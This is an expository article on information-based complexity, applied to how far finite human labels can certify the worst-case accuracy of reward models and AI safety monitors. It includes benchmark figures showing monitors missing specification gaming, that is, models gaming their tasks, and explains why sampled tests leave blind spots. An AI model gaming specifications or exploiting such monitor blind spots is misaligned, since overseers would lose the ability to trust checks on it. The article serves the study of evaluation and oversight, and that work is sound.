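# Can finite samples certify worst-case accuracy? Information-based complexity and the checking of reward models and monitors

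## What it means to certify a learned component from samples

Information-based complexity is the mathematical study of how accurately anyone can solve a problem from incomplete data. In the standard case, an investigator can evaluate an unknown function at only finitely many inputs and must estimate its values everywhere else. Each evaluation takes time or other resources. The theory gives the smallest error that any estimation method could guarantee, regardless of the computer used.

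Information-based complexity grew out of work on individual problems, such as Nikolai Bakhvalov's papers, beginning in 1959, on the error of methods for computing integrals in several variables. Joseph Traub and Henryk Woźniakowski turned such results into a general theory in a 1980 monograph. In *A Brief History of Information-Based Complexity* (2009), Traub describes the field as studying problems whose information is "partial, contaminated, and priced".

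Developers of AI systems face a problem of this kind when they check the learned functions they rely on for safety. These include reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and monitors, which observe its behaviour afterwards. The information from human labels is partial because people can label only some of the possible inputs, contaminated because they sometimes make mistakes, and priced because they must be paid. The problem is to determine how much a finite set of labels can guarantee about the unlabelled inputs.

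### Reward models and monitors

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback: a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge has chosen one response and rejected the other. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

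$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of 1 in the score means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes no predicted preference, and the constant can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, calls two rewards equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same best language model under the usual training objective, so the constant doesn't matter for either purpose. It causes problems when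 someone compares scores across prompts or releases any answer that scores above a fixed threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later behaviour, and advises against treating the raw score as an absolute quantity.

More data of the same sort would not determine the constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. Defining a reward model's error therefore requires a convention, such as shifting the scores to average zero for each prompt. Some other reward models do not have this problem. An outcome reward model, as Lambert explains, learns from responses labelled "correct" or "incorrect" and returns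 a probability of correctness, so shifting its output changes its prediction.

A monitor reads what an AI system has done and flags misbehaviour. Its miss rate is the share of misbehaviour it passes as harmless, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for 22 language models on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54. Yang and colleagues mostly chose cheap models, because monitoring costs money on every transcript, so the absolute rates don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

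They also fine-tuned a small model as a monitor, which bears more directly on certification. Training on insecure code and similar violations cut its miss rate on that category from 0.59 to zero, with a false alarm rate of 0.03. On coding tasks where a model games the specification, its miss rate was 0.86. An evaluator who had labelled examples only from the first category would have found the monitor almost perfect.

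### The component, the reference judgement and the error

Checking a component involves three functions. Write $g(x)$ for the component's output on an input $x$; for a reward model, $x$ is a prompt together with a response. Write $f(x)$ for the reference judgement, the correct score or label for that input. The error function is the difference,

$$h(x) = g(x) - f(x).$$

For a monitor that outputs 1 for "misbehaviour" and 0 for "harmless", $h$ is −1 at a miss, +1 at a false alarm and 0 everywhere else.

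The owner of the component has its weights and can compute $g$ at any input. They can't compute the reference judgement $f$ this way. They learn $f(x)$ by paying a person or a panel to judge $x$, so they learn $h(x)$ only at the judged inputs. Running the component on more inputs gives no new values of $h$ unless those inputs are also labelled.

An analyst with access to the weights can still sometimes compute a limit $a$ on how much $g$ changes per unit of distance between inputs. If $f$ changes by at most $b$ per unit, then $h$ changes by at most $a+b$ per unit. But $b$ is a claim about correct judgement, so the analyst can't calculate it from the component.

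Some inputs are also easier to label than others. For the cases of specification gaming, Yang and colleagues kept a response only if two experts independently agreed that the model was gaming the task, since gaming is often hard to tell from incompetence. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it excludes the doubtful cases, which a monitor will encounter in use.

Two ways of measuring the size of $h$ recur throughout the subject. The worst-case error, or uniform norm, is the largest absolute value that $h$ takes over all inputs in the domain (strictly, the least upper bound):

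$$\|h\|_\infty = \sup_x |h(x)|.$$

The mean error is the average of $|h(x)|$ when $x$ is drawn from a stated distribution, and it can be much smaller than the worst-case error. Suppose $x$ is drawn uniformly from a line of length 1, and $h$ is zero except on a stretch of length 0.001, where it rises linearly to 1 and then falls linearly back to zero. The worst-case error is 1, but the mean error is the area of that triangle, 0.0005. An evaluator who draws 100 inputs at random misses the spike about 90% of the time, and one who draws 1,000 still misses it about 37% of the time.

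The gap between worst-case and mean error is wider still for a yes-or-no monitor. A single mistake makes the worst-case error 1, while the mean error is the frequency of mistakes. If one transcript in a thousand contains misbehaviour, a monitor that never flags anything has a mean error of 0.001 and a miss rate of 100%. The mean depends on the mix of inputs, which is why a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad cases reports the error rate for each kind separately.

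### Three strengths of certificate

Here, a certificate is an error bound together with the assumptions and evidence it follows from. Certificates differ in which inputs they cover.

The strongest guarantee is that $|h(x)|$ never exceeds a stated $\varepsilon$ for any input in the domain. A weaker one covers only the neighbourhood of a single input, such as all images within a small distance of one photograph. Verification researchers make the same distinction for robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the output. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) distinguish local robustness, which concerns perturbations around one given input, from global robustness, which concerns all pairs of nearby inputs. The version they verify excludes inputs on which the network has low confidence. Global robustness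 is much harder to prove because a verifier has to compare two runs of the network while both inputs vary. They report that tools for local robustness can handle thousands of artificial neurons, while earlier tools for global robustness could handle only tens.

Robustness, however, depends only on $g$, so a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere is perfectly robust. To infer accuracy from robustness, someone must label the central input and assume that the correct label stays the same across the neighbourhood. Under that assumption, one label and one robustness proof are enough to check infinitely many inputs.

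The remaining kind of certificate bounds how often the component fails on inputs from a given distribution. The bound comes with a confidence level because the sample might have contained unusually few failures. For example, a certificate might state that "with 95% confidence, the monitor errs on fewer than one in a thousand transcripts like last month's". *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certificates of this kind for regulators. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. A statistical tool would then perturb inputs at random, run the system on each variant and estimate the failure probability from the spread of the system's confidence scores, without access to its weights. The method assumes that those scores follow a normal distribution, after a transformation if necessary, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this does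 not hold in every domain. The method also treats failures as random and does not cover an adversary who searches for them.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, describes a trade-off between worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. Worst-case guarantees hold even in extreme situations but are hard to obtain for large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the input distribution that may fail in practice.

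*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) grades verification more finely, on eleven levels. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a standardised set of tests is level 2, and automated red-teaming (a search for inputs that make the system fail) is level 4. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A benchmark of 3,010 labelled examples belongs at level 2.

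### Ten samples on a circle

The spike defeated the evaluator because nothing had excluded it in advance. To get any guarantee at unsampled inputs, the evaluator needs some prior knowledge about the unknown function, and information-based complexity expresses that knowledge as a model class: the set $F$ of all functions that the unknown function might be. A point sample is the function's value at one chosen input. The minimal error $e(n)$ is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over the whole class from $n$ point samples. In symbols, with $\Phi$ for the rule that turns the sampled values into an estimate of the function,

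$$e(n) = \inf_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\,\Phi}\ \sup_{h \in F}\ \big\|h - \Phi(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_n))\big\|_\infty .$$

The infimum runs over every choice of sampling points and every rule, so a lower bound on $e(n)$ applies to every such method, including those not yet invented.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, work out one case exactly. The inputs are the points of a circle of circumference 1, and $\mathrm{dist}(x,y)$ is the shorter way round from $x$ to $y$. The model class holds every function whose value changes by no more than the distance travelled:

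$$|h(x) - h(y)| \le \mathrm{dist}(x,y) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz functions with constant 1.

Suppose an evaluator samples at $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and finds the values $v_1,\dots,v_n$. The value at any other point $x$ can exceed $v_i$ by at most the distance from $x$ to $x_i$, and this holds for every $i$ at once. The highest and the lowest function that fit the data are therefore

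$$h^+(x) = \min_i\big(v_i + \mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)\big), \qquad h^-(x) = \max_i\big(v_i - \mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)\big).$$

The upper and lower limits both belong to the class, so the evaluator cannot narrow the range between them. Suppose neighbouring samples at 0.2 and 0.3 have values 0.30 and 0.34. At the midpoint, 0.25, the upper limit is the smaller of 0.35 and 0.39, and the lower limit is the larger of 0.25 and 0.29. The true value therefore lies between 0.29 and 0.35, and the best estimate is the middle of that range, 0.32, with an error of at most 0.03.

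In general, the best estimate is the midpoint of $h^+$ and $h^-$, and its error at $x$ is at most half the gap between them. Half the gap is at most the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample, because the value at $x$ differs from the value at that sample by at most that distance. With $n$ equally spaced samples, the points farthest from any sample lie midway between two neighbours, at distance $1/(2n)$, so $e(n) \le 1/(2n)$.

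No other method does better, and the proof uses a fooling function: a member of the class that is zero at every sampled input and large somewhere else. Here the function to use is the distance to the nearest sample,

$$h_0(x) = \min_i \mathrm{dist}(x,x_i).$$

The graph of $h_0$ is a row of tents that touch zero at the samples. Both $h_0$ and $-h_0$ belong to the class, and both are zero at every sample, so any method must return the same estimate for both. At the top of the tallest tent, the two functions differ by twice the tent's height, so the estimate must be wrong by at least the tent's height for one of them.

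It remains to see how low an evaluator can keep the tallest tent by placing the samples well. Around each of the $n$ samples, mark the stretch of circle within distance $r$. These stretches have total length at most $2nr$. If $r$ is less than $1/(2n)$, they cannot cover the whole circle, and some point lies at distance $r$ or more from every sample. The tallest tent therefore has height at least $1/(2n)$ wherever the samples go, and

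$$e(n) = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

Ten samples guarantee an error of 0.05 and no less; a guarantee of 0.01 takes fifty.

Choosing each sample based on earlier answers does not help here. If every answer is zero, such an adaptive procedure samples some set of $n$ points, and the fooling function for that set would have given the same answers.

When the unknown function is a component's error, the list of zeros means that the component agreed with the reference judgement on every test. Krieg and Ullrich point out that in this example zeros are the least informative data an evaluator can receive. In the numerical case above, the possible error at the midpoint was 0.03 because the two readings differed; if they had been equal, it would have been 0.05. A perfect score on ten equally spaced tests therefore certifies a worst-case error of 0.05, and does so only because of the assumption about slope.

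If the function may change $L$ times as fast, every tent grows $L$ times as tall and the minimal error becomes $L/(2n)$. The spike described earlier climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.0005, a slope of 2,000. In a class that admits such slopes, an evaluator needs more than 1,000 equally spaced samples to guarantee an error below 1. With slopes of at most 1, a spike on the same base could reach a height of only 0.0005. This restriction also brings the worst-case and mean errors closer together, since the minimal mean error over the circle is $1/(4n)$, half the worst-case figure. On a circle, halving the guaranteed error takes only twice as many samples, but for many classes of functions with many input variables the sample count grows much faster.

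### Why a worst case over a class

Krieg and Ullrich argue that certifying one component's unknown error function is the same problem as certifying every function in a class. Before testing, the evaluator does not know the error function $h$, only some of its properties, such as that it changes slowly. The class consists of all functions with those properties. A bound that fails for even one of them is no guarantee, because the evaluator has no grounds for ruling out that $h$ is that function. The worst case over the class is therefore the best guarantee that the prior knowledge supports. Using it does not require a pessimistic assumption about how the component was produced.

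A critic can attack a guarantee of this kind, or a claim that none is possible, by disputing the assumed class of functions. Knowing more about $h$ may justify a smaller class, which may lower the minimal error and weaken the claim of impossibility. But if the class rests on assumptions that $h$ does not satisfy, the guarantee does not cover $h$. Krieg and Ullrich concede that the proper class is unclear in many applications, and they mention that one can instead treat the unknown function as random and study average errors.

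For reward models and monitors, the class is hard to specify. A limit on slope requires a distance between inputs, and the obvious distances between texts can be small even when the correct scores differ greatly. If distance is the number of edited words, inserting "not" into a sentence of medical advice moves the text by a distance of one but may change the reference judgement from a high score to a low one. Unless the component reproduces each of these jumps, its error function has them too, and $L$ in the bound $L/(2n)$ is large.

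## Theorems on smooth functions

Suppose an evaluator has solved that problem. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, so the inputs fill a $d$-dimensional cube, and the evaluator knows a limit on how fast the error function can change. With such a limit, fifty samples guarantee an error of 0.01 on the circle, which has one dimension. With ten or a hundred variables, the number of samples needed depends on how the evaluator measures change and what else they know about the function. For most of the usual classes of smooth functions, it grows exponentially with $d$, which is called the curse of dimensionality.

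### Covering the cube

Take the distance between two inputs to be the largest difference in any one coordinate,

$$\|x-y\|_\infty = \max_j |x_j - y_j| ,$$

which mathematicians call the maximum norm. Let the model class hold every function that changes by no more than this distance. No two points of the cube are more than 1 apart, so a function in the class varies by at most 1 in total, and one sample at the centre already guarantees an error of 1/2.

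As on the circle, the fooling function is the distance to the nearest sample, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ requires every point of the cube to lie within $\varepsilon$ of one of the $n$ samples. In the maximum norm, the points within $\varepsilon$ of a sample form a small cube with side $2\varepsilon$ and volume $(2\varepsilon)^d$. The small cubes must cover a total volume of 1, so

$$n \ \ge\ \Big(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Big)^{d}.$$

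When $1/(2\varepsilon)$ is a whole number, dividing each axis into $1/(2\varepsilon)$ equal parts and sampling the centre of every grid cell achieves this bound.

An error of 0.1 therefore takes $5^d$ samples, which is 5 for one variable, 9,765,625 for ten and about $8 \times 10^{69}$ for a hundred. Halving the error multiplies the count by $2^d$, or 1,024 for ten variables.

On the circle, the minimal mean error was half the worst-case error. In high dimensions the two are nearly equal, because most of a cell's volume lies near its surface, far from the sample at its centre. The average distance to the nearest grid point is $\varepsilon d/(d+1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.05 for one variable, 0.091 for ten and 0.099 for a hundred, so in high dimensions the fooling function is close to its greatest height almost everywhere. Krieg and Ullrich use this fact to show that any method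 with fixed sampling points needs at least $(1/(8\varepsilon))^d$ samples to guarantee even a single number, the function's average over the cube.

Other common distances give larger counts. If the evaluator knows only that the slope in each variable separately is at most 1, the function may change between two points by as much as the sum of their coordinate differences. The points within $\varepsilon$ of a sample then have volume at most $(2\varepsilon)^d/d!$, so for ten variables and an error of 0.1 the bound rises from about 10 million to $3.5 \times 10^{13}$.

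Part of this increase comes from scale, since a function of ten variables with slope 1 in each can vary by 10 over the cube. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2013) considers functions whose slope limit $L_d$, measured with ordinary Euclidean distance, can depend on the number of variables $d$. For computing averages over the cube, the curse disappears only if $L_d\sqrt d$ tends to zero. The diagonal of the cube has length $\sqrt d$, so $L_d\sqrt d$ is the most that the function can vary, and lowering the slope limit removes the curse only when the function becomes almost constant.

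### Functions with bounded derivatives

The fooling functions so far have had kinks, but an evaluator may have reason to believe that the error function has none. The standard way to express this belief is to choose a whole number $s$ and require that every partial derivative up to order $s$ exist, be continuous and have absolute value at most 1.

Bakhvalov showed in 1959 that, for a fixed number of variables, the samples needed to compute the average of such a function grow like $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. Doubling the smoothness halves the exponent, which looks like a large saving. But his result left open how the constants in front depended on $d$. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2016), in *Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces*, settled the matter with bounds on both sides:

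$$c_s^{\,d}\,\Big(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/s} \ \le\ n \ \le\ C_s^{\,d}\,\Big(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/s},$$

where $c_s$ and $C_s$ depend only on $s$. For any fixed $s$, the count grows faster than exponentially in $d$.

To build their fooling function, they start with a function that is zero in a small neighbourhood of each sample and rises to 1 farther away. They then replace its value at every point with the average over a small region around that point, and repeat this $s$ times. Each round smooths the kinks further. The smoothed function is still zero at the samples because the original function was zero throughout a neighbourhood of each one.

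Hinrichs and colleagues' explicit formula shows how strongly the lower bound on the number of samples depends on smoothness. For 100 variables and an error of 0.1, the bound is about $10^{194}$ samples when $s=1$ and about $1.5\times10^{29}$ when $s=2$. When $s=3$ it is less than one sample, and it becomes useful only at roughly 1,200 variables. They therefore describe the curse as delayed for large $s$.

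These lower bounds for averages also hold for uniform recovery, which means estimating the function at every point with a small worst-case error, because anyone who has such an estimate can average it. Krieg (2018), in *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions*, asked how much harder uniform recovery is. For even $s$ and small enough $\varepsilon$, he found that the required number of samples lies between two expressions of the form

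$$\big(c\,\sqrt d\;\varepsilon^{-1/s}\big)^d ,$$

with different constants $c$ that depend only on $s$. At a fixed error, the count for uniform recovery grows like $d^{d/2}$ for every even $s$, apart from the factor $c^d$, while the count for averages grows like $d^{d/s}$. Krieg concludes that uniform recovery is significantly harder than averaging exactly when $s$ is 3 or more. For odd $s$ from 3 upwards, his upper and lower bounds do not quite meet.

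### Infinitely smooth functions

The strongest assumption of this type is that the function has derivatives of every order and that none of them exceeds 1 in absolute value. These functions are so smooth that their Taylor series converge to them. Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski proved in 2009 that uniform recovery still suffers from the curse: for any error below 1, it takes at least

$$2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$$

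samples, where $\lfloor d/2\rfloor$ is half the number of variables, rounded down. For 100 variables this is $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$.

The proof, which Krieg and Ullrich sketch, needs only linear algebra. Write $m=\lfloor d/2\rfloor$, group the variables in pairs and add up each pair: $y_1 = x_1+x_2$, $y_2=x_3+x_4$, and so on up to $y_m$. Now consider all functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i\in\{0,1\}^m} a_i\; y_1^{i_1} y_2^{i_2}\cdots y_m^{i_m}.$$

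Each $y_j$ is either in a term or not, so there are $2^m$ terms, each with a coefficient $a_i$ to choose. Requiring $f$ to be zero at a sample gives one linear equation in the coefficients. With fewer than $2^m$ samples there are fewer equations than unknowns, so some function of this form is zero at every sample but not everywhere. Multiplying it by a suitable constant makes its largest absolute value on the cube equal to 1.

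To show that this function belongs to the class, we bound its derivatives. With all the other sums fixed, $f$ is linear in $y_j$, which ranges from 0 to 2. Since $f$ stays between −1 and 1, its slope is at most 1 in absolute value, and so is every first derivative. Each first derivative has the same form as $f$, with one sum fewer, so the same argument bounds the higher derivatives. Differentiating twice within the same pair gives zero. All derivatives are therefore at most 1 in absolute value, and $f$ belongs to the class. The pairing matters because a single variable ranges only from 0 to 1, so the slope could be as large as 2.

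Both $f$ and $-f$ belong to the class and both are zero at every sample, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1 for one of them. An evaluator who takes no samples and estimates zero everywhere has an error of at most 1, so taking fewer than $2^m$ samples does not improve the guarantee. In the smallest case, with two variables and one sample at the centre, the function $x_1+x_2-1$ is zero at the sample and equals 1 at the corner $(1,1)$.

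The bound holds for every linear measurement, including local averages and derivatives at a point, because each one puts a single linear equation on the coefficients.

The theorem also shows why a convergence rate can be misleading. For functions with bounded mixed derivatives (up to order $s$ in each variable separately), the error of an algorithm that Sergey Smolyak published in 1963 falls almost as fast as $n^{-s}$, whatever the number of variables. But this rate describes the error only once $n$ is large enough. These function classes contain the infinitely smooth class, so their minimal error also stays at 1 until $n$ reaches $2^m$.

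### A smooth class that escapes

A different limit on the derivatives changes the result. Vybíral (2013), in *Weak and quasi-polynomial tractability of approximation of infinitely differentiable functions*, considered infinitely smooth functions on a cube of side 1 centred at the origin that satisfy

$$\sum_{|\beta| = k} \frac{\|D^\beta f\|_\infty}{\beta!} \ \le\ 1 \qquad\text{for every } k = 0,1,2,\dots$$

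The sum runs over all partial derivatives $D^\beta f$ of total order $k$, and $\beta!$ is the product of the factorials of the orders in the separate variables. For $k=1$, the condition requires the largest slopes in each variable to sum to at most 1. With 100 variables, these slopes can average at most 0.01, while the class of Novak and Woźniakowski allows a slope of 1 in each variable. The function $x_1+x_2-1$ violates Vybíral's condition because its two slopes sum to 2.

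His recovery method is a Taylor polynomial around the centre of the cube. No coordinate is farther than 1/2 from the centre, so the polynomial of degree $k$ has an error of at most $(1/2)^{k+1}$ at every point. Its coefficients are derivatives at the centre, and the evaluator can estimate them as closely as desired from differences between function values at

$$\binom{d+k}{k}$$

closely spaced points. An error of 0.1 takes degree 3, hence 286 samples for ten variables and 176,851 for a hundred. In general the count grows like a power of $d$, with an exponent that rises slowly as the permitted error shrinks, a property that the field calls quasi-polynomial tractability. This result is for the uniform norm, as the $2^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ theorem is.

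Vybíral's class allows the $k$-th derivative in a single variable to reach $k!$, where the class of Novak and Woźniakowski allows only 1, so it is not simply a more restricted version of theirs. It avoids the curse because it limits the combined influence of all the variables. Krieg and Ullrich conclude from such examples that classical smoothness is usually a poor assumption for problems with many variables, but that it would be incorrect to claim in general that smoothness does not help.

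However, the method would be hard to use with human labels, because it needs nearly exact values. Estimating a third derivative means dividing by the cube of the spacing between points, so at a spacing of 0.01, labelling errors of 0.001 can shift the estimate by more than 1,000.

### Choosing samples in response to earlier answers

An evaluator can choose each input after seeing the earlier results, as red-teamers usually do when they follow up on whatever looked suspicious. Krieg and Ullrich give a classical theorem that limits the gain from such adaptive choices. It applies when the class is symmetric (if it contains $h$ it also contains $-h$) and convex (it contains every weighted average of two of its members). For point samples, adaptivity can then reduce the guaranteed error by at most a factor of two, and in the uniform norm it does not reduce it at all. The reason is the same as for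 the circle, where an adaptive procedure that saw only zeros did no better than a fixed set of points.

The classes defined so far by slopes and derivatives are all convex and symmetric. For other classes, adaptivity can help greatly. Suppose an evaluator knows that a continuous function rises steadily from −1 to 1 along a line of length 1 and wants to find where it crosses zero. Nine equally spaced samples locate the crossing to within 0.05. Nine samples each taken at the midpoint of the remaining interval locate it to within 0.001, because the sign of each value shows which half to discard. The class of rising functions is not symmetric, since their negatives fall.

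One might also object that certification does not require recovering the error function everywhere. The evaluator needs only its largest absolute value, and a clever search might find that with much less data. For convex and symmetric classes, the saving is limited. Krieg cites the inequalities

$$n_{\text{rec}}(2\varepsilon) \ \le\ n_{\max}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ n_{\text{rec}}(\varepsilon),$$

where $n_{\text{rec}}(\varepsilon)$ is the number of samples for uniform recovery with error $\varepsilon$ and $n_{\max}(\varepsilon)$ the number for estimating the function's maximum to within $\varepsilon$. For the Lipschitz class in the maximum norm, estimating the maximum of a function of 100 variables to within 0.1 still takes at least $2.5^{100}$ samples, about $6\times10^{39}$. And if all the answers were zero, an evaluator who wants to certify that the error never exceeds 0.1 needs the full $5^{100}$,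 because with fewer samples some function in the class fits the answers and exceeds 0.1.

### Random samples

Choosing inputs at random makes averages easy to estimate. If an evaluator draws $n$ inputs independently and averages the function's values there, the typical error of the result (the root of its mean square) is at most

$$\frac{\|f\|_2}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \|f\|_2 = \sqrt{\text{average of } f(x)^2}.$$

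The Monte Carlo method estimates a function's mean by averaging its values at random points. If those values lie between −1 and 1, 100 draws give a typical error of at most 0.1 and 10,000 draws give at most 0.01, for any number of variables and even if the function is not smooth. An evaluator can estimate a component's mean error by applying this method to $|h|$. With fixed sampling points, however, guaranteeing an accurate estimate of even the average of a Lipschitz function would require exponentially many labels in the number of variables.

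The evaluator also gets something weaker than a guarantee, because the bound holds for each function separately and only on average over the random draws. A particular draw may give a large error for the function being tested, and every draw gives a large error for some functions in the class.

For uniform recovery, randomness usually helps much less. A single fooling function is no longer enough to prove a lower bound, because random points would probably hit the places where it is large. Bakhvalov's idea, which computer scientists know as Yao's principle, is to choose the function at random too. If every deterministic method does badly on average over the random functions, then every randomised method does badly on at least one of them.

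The Lipschitz class shows how this works. We can divide the cube into $5^d$ cells with side 0.2, put a tent of height 0.1 in each cell that falls to zero at the walls, and toss a coin to decide whether each tent points up or down. Every resulting function belongs to the class. A sample inside a cell reveals the direction of only that cell's tent. In an unsampled cell, any estimate has at least an even chance of being wrong by 0.1 or more at the centre. With ten variables there are 9,765,625 cells, so 9 million samples leave at least 765,625 unsampled. The chance that the error is below 0.1 everywhere is then at most 1 in $2^{765{,}625}$.

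Kunsch (2017), in *High-Dimensional Function Approximation*, proved a similar result for the infinitely smooth class of Novak and Woźniakowski. To bring the expected uniform error down to 1/30, any randomised method needs more than

$$2^{\lfloor d/3\rfloor - 1}$$

measurements, or more than 4 billion for 100 variables. The bound covers adaptive methods and arbitrary linear measurements. Kunsch also considered a smaller class, in which the derivatives in every direction, and not only along the coordinate axes, have absolute value at most 1. There the required number grows roughly exponentially in $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$, with or without randomness. The additional assumption thus achieves what random sampling could not.

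Random samples can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the error is a root mean square, which gives little weight to large errors on a small part of the domain. Krieg and Ullrich describe a class of functions with a limit on the mean square of their mixed first derivatives. Deterministic recovery of this class suffers from the curse even under this error measure. With random samples, the number needed for an expected error of 0.1 grows only like $d^{2.3}$.

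### Structure that makes recovery tractable

The assumptions that most reliably remove the curse concern how the variables combine. The simplest is that they do not interact, so that the function is a sum of functions of one variable each:

$$h(x) = h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2)+\dots+h_d(x_d).$$

If a function is a sum of $d$ one-variable parts and also satisfies the Lipschitz condition in the maximum norm, the slope limits of the parts must sum to at most 1, because the effects of the variables can add up when they all change at once. The evaluator can now study one variable at a time, holding the others at 1/2. Five equally spaced samples per variable determine each part to within 0.1 times its slope limit, so the total error is at most 0.1. The centre of the cube is one of the five samples for every variable, so the total is $4d+1$ samples. For 100 variables, the count falls from $8\times10^{69}$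 to 401, with the same guarantee in the uniform norm.

The 401 samples cannot confirm that the variables don't interact. Each sample changes at most one variable from its central value, so the interaction $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ is zero at all of them.

Many results allow limited interaction or replace the sum with another form. The table lists several from Krieg and Ullrich's survey. The norm for functions of a single weighted sum of the variables comes from *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (Krieg, 2019).

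| Assumption about the function | Norm | Growth in the number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of functions of at most $m$ variables each, with $m$ growing no faster than $\log d$ | Root mean square | Polynomial in $d$ |
| Lipschitz, with Fourier coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1 | Mean or root mean square | Polynomial in $d$ |
| Unchanged by any reordering of the variables, with bounded mixed first derivatives | Root mean square, random samples | Independent of $d$ |
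| Smooth function of one weighted sum of the variables | Uniform | Slower than exponential in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Product of one-variable functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and slopes of at most 1 | Uniform | Polynomial in $d$ |

The result for products depends on the slope of the factors, and Krieg proved that the curse returns when they may have slope 2. A factor can then be zero on half of its interval and climb to 1 on the other half, so the product of $d$ such factors is zero except in one corner of the cube. There are $2^d$ corners, and an evaluator who leaves any of them unsampled may miss the function. With slopes below 2, a factor that reaches 1 anywhere is positive at 1/2, so an evaluator can detect any product that reaches 1 with a single sample at the centre of the cube.

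Low-degree polynomials are easy to approximate in every norm. A polynomial of total degree $k$ in $d$ variables has $\binom{d+k}{k}$ coefficients, and that many well-placed exact samples determine it. A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables needs 5,151 samples. The functions in Novak and Woźniakowski's proof are also polynomials, but with 100 variables their degree can be as high as 50.

If the function combines only a few terms from a long list of candidates, an evaluator can often recover it without knowing in advance which terms matter. The Fourier condition in the table describes functions that are close to such combinations, but the guarantee for them covers only mean and root-mean-square error. The method that Krieg and Ullrich discuss needs few samples, but it searches a space of at least $2^d$ dimensions, which would take impossibly long for large $d$.

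All the variables may also matter, but to very different degrees. Weimar (2013), in *Several Approaches to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied infinitely smooth functions whose slope in variable $j$ is at most a weight $\gamma_j$, with matching limits on the higher derivatives. In the uniform norm, the curse is absent exactly when the average of $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_d$ tends to zero as $d$ grows. If 1% of the variables always have weight 1, however large $d$ is, the average never falls below 0.01 and the curse remains. If the weights fall like $1/j^2$, the required number of measurements has an upper bound that does not depend on $d$.

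Kernel spaces (reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces) give the clearest contrast between the norms. In such a space, the kernel value $k(x,x)$ is the square of the largest value that a function of norm at most 1 can take at $x$. Let $W$ be the average of $k(x,x)$ over all inputs. Krieg and Ullrich show that about $324\,W/\varepsilon^2$ well-chosen samples guarantee a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$. With $W=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 32,400 samples for any number of variables $d$. When $W$ grows with $d$, the guarantee can become useless. Vybíral found in 2020 that for one space of simple trigonometric functions, where $W=2^d$, even computing an average to within $1/\sqrt2$ takes at least $2^{d-1}$ fixed samples.

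Kunsch studied periodic kernel spaces in which $W=1$ for every $d$ but uniform recovery by deterministic methods still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. A function in such a space can equal 1 at some point while being tiny almost everywhere else. In one typical case its root mean square is at most $2^{-d/2}$, or about $10^{-15}$ for 100 variables. An evaluator who takes no samples and estimates zero everywhere would then have almost no root-mean-square error but could still be wrong by 1 at some input. For many of these spaces, Kunsch found a randomised method that avoids the curse in the uniform norm, using a number of measurements that grows only slightly faster than $d$. Each measurement is a random combination of all the function's Fourier coefficients, whereas a label gives the function's value at a single input.

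## Theorems and experiments on neural networks learned from samples

A sum of one-variable functions is easy to recover because it has a short description. A neural network of fixed size also has a short description, its list of weights. But if the unknown function is a network of the most widely studied kind, recovering it with small error at every input takes far more samples than it has weights.

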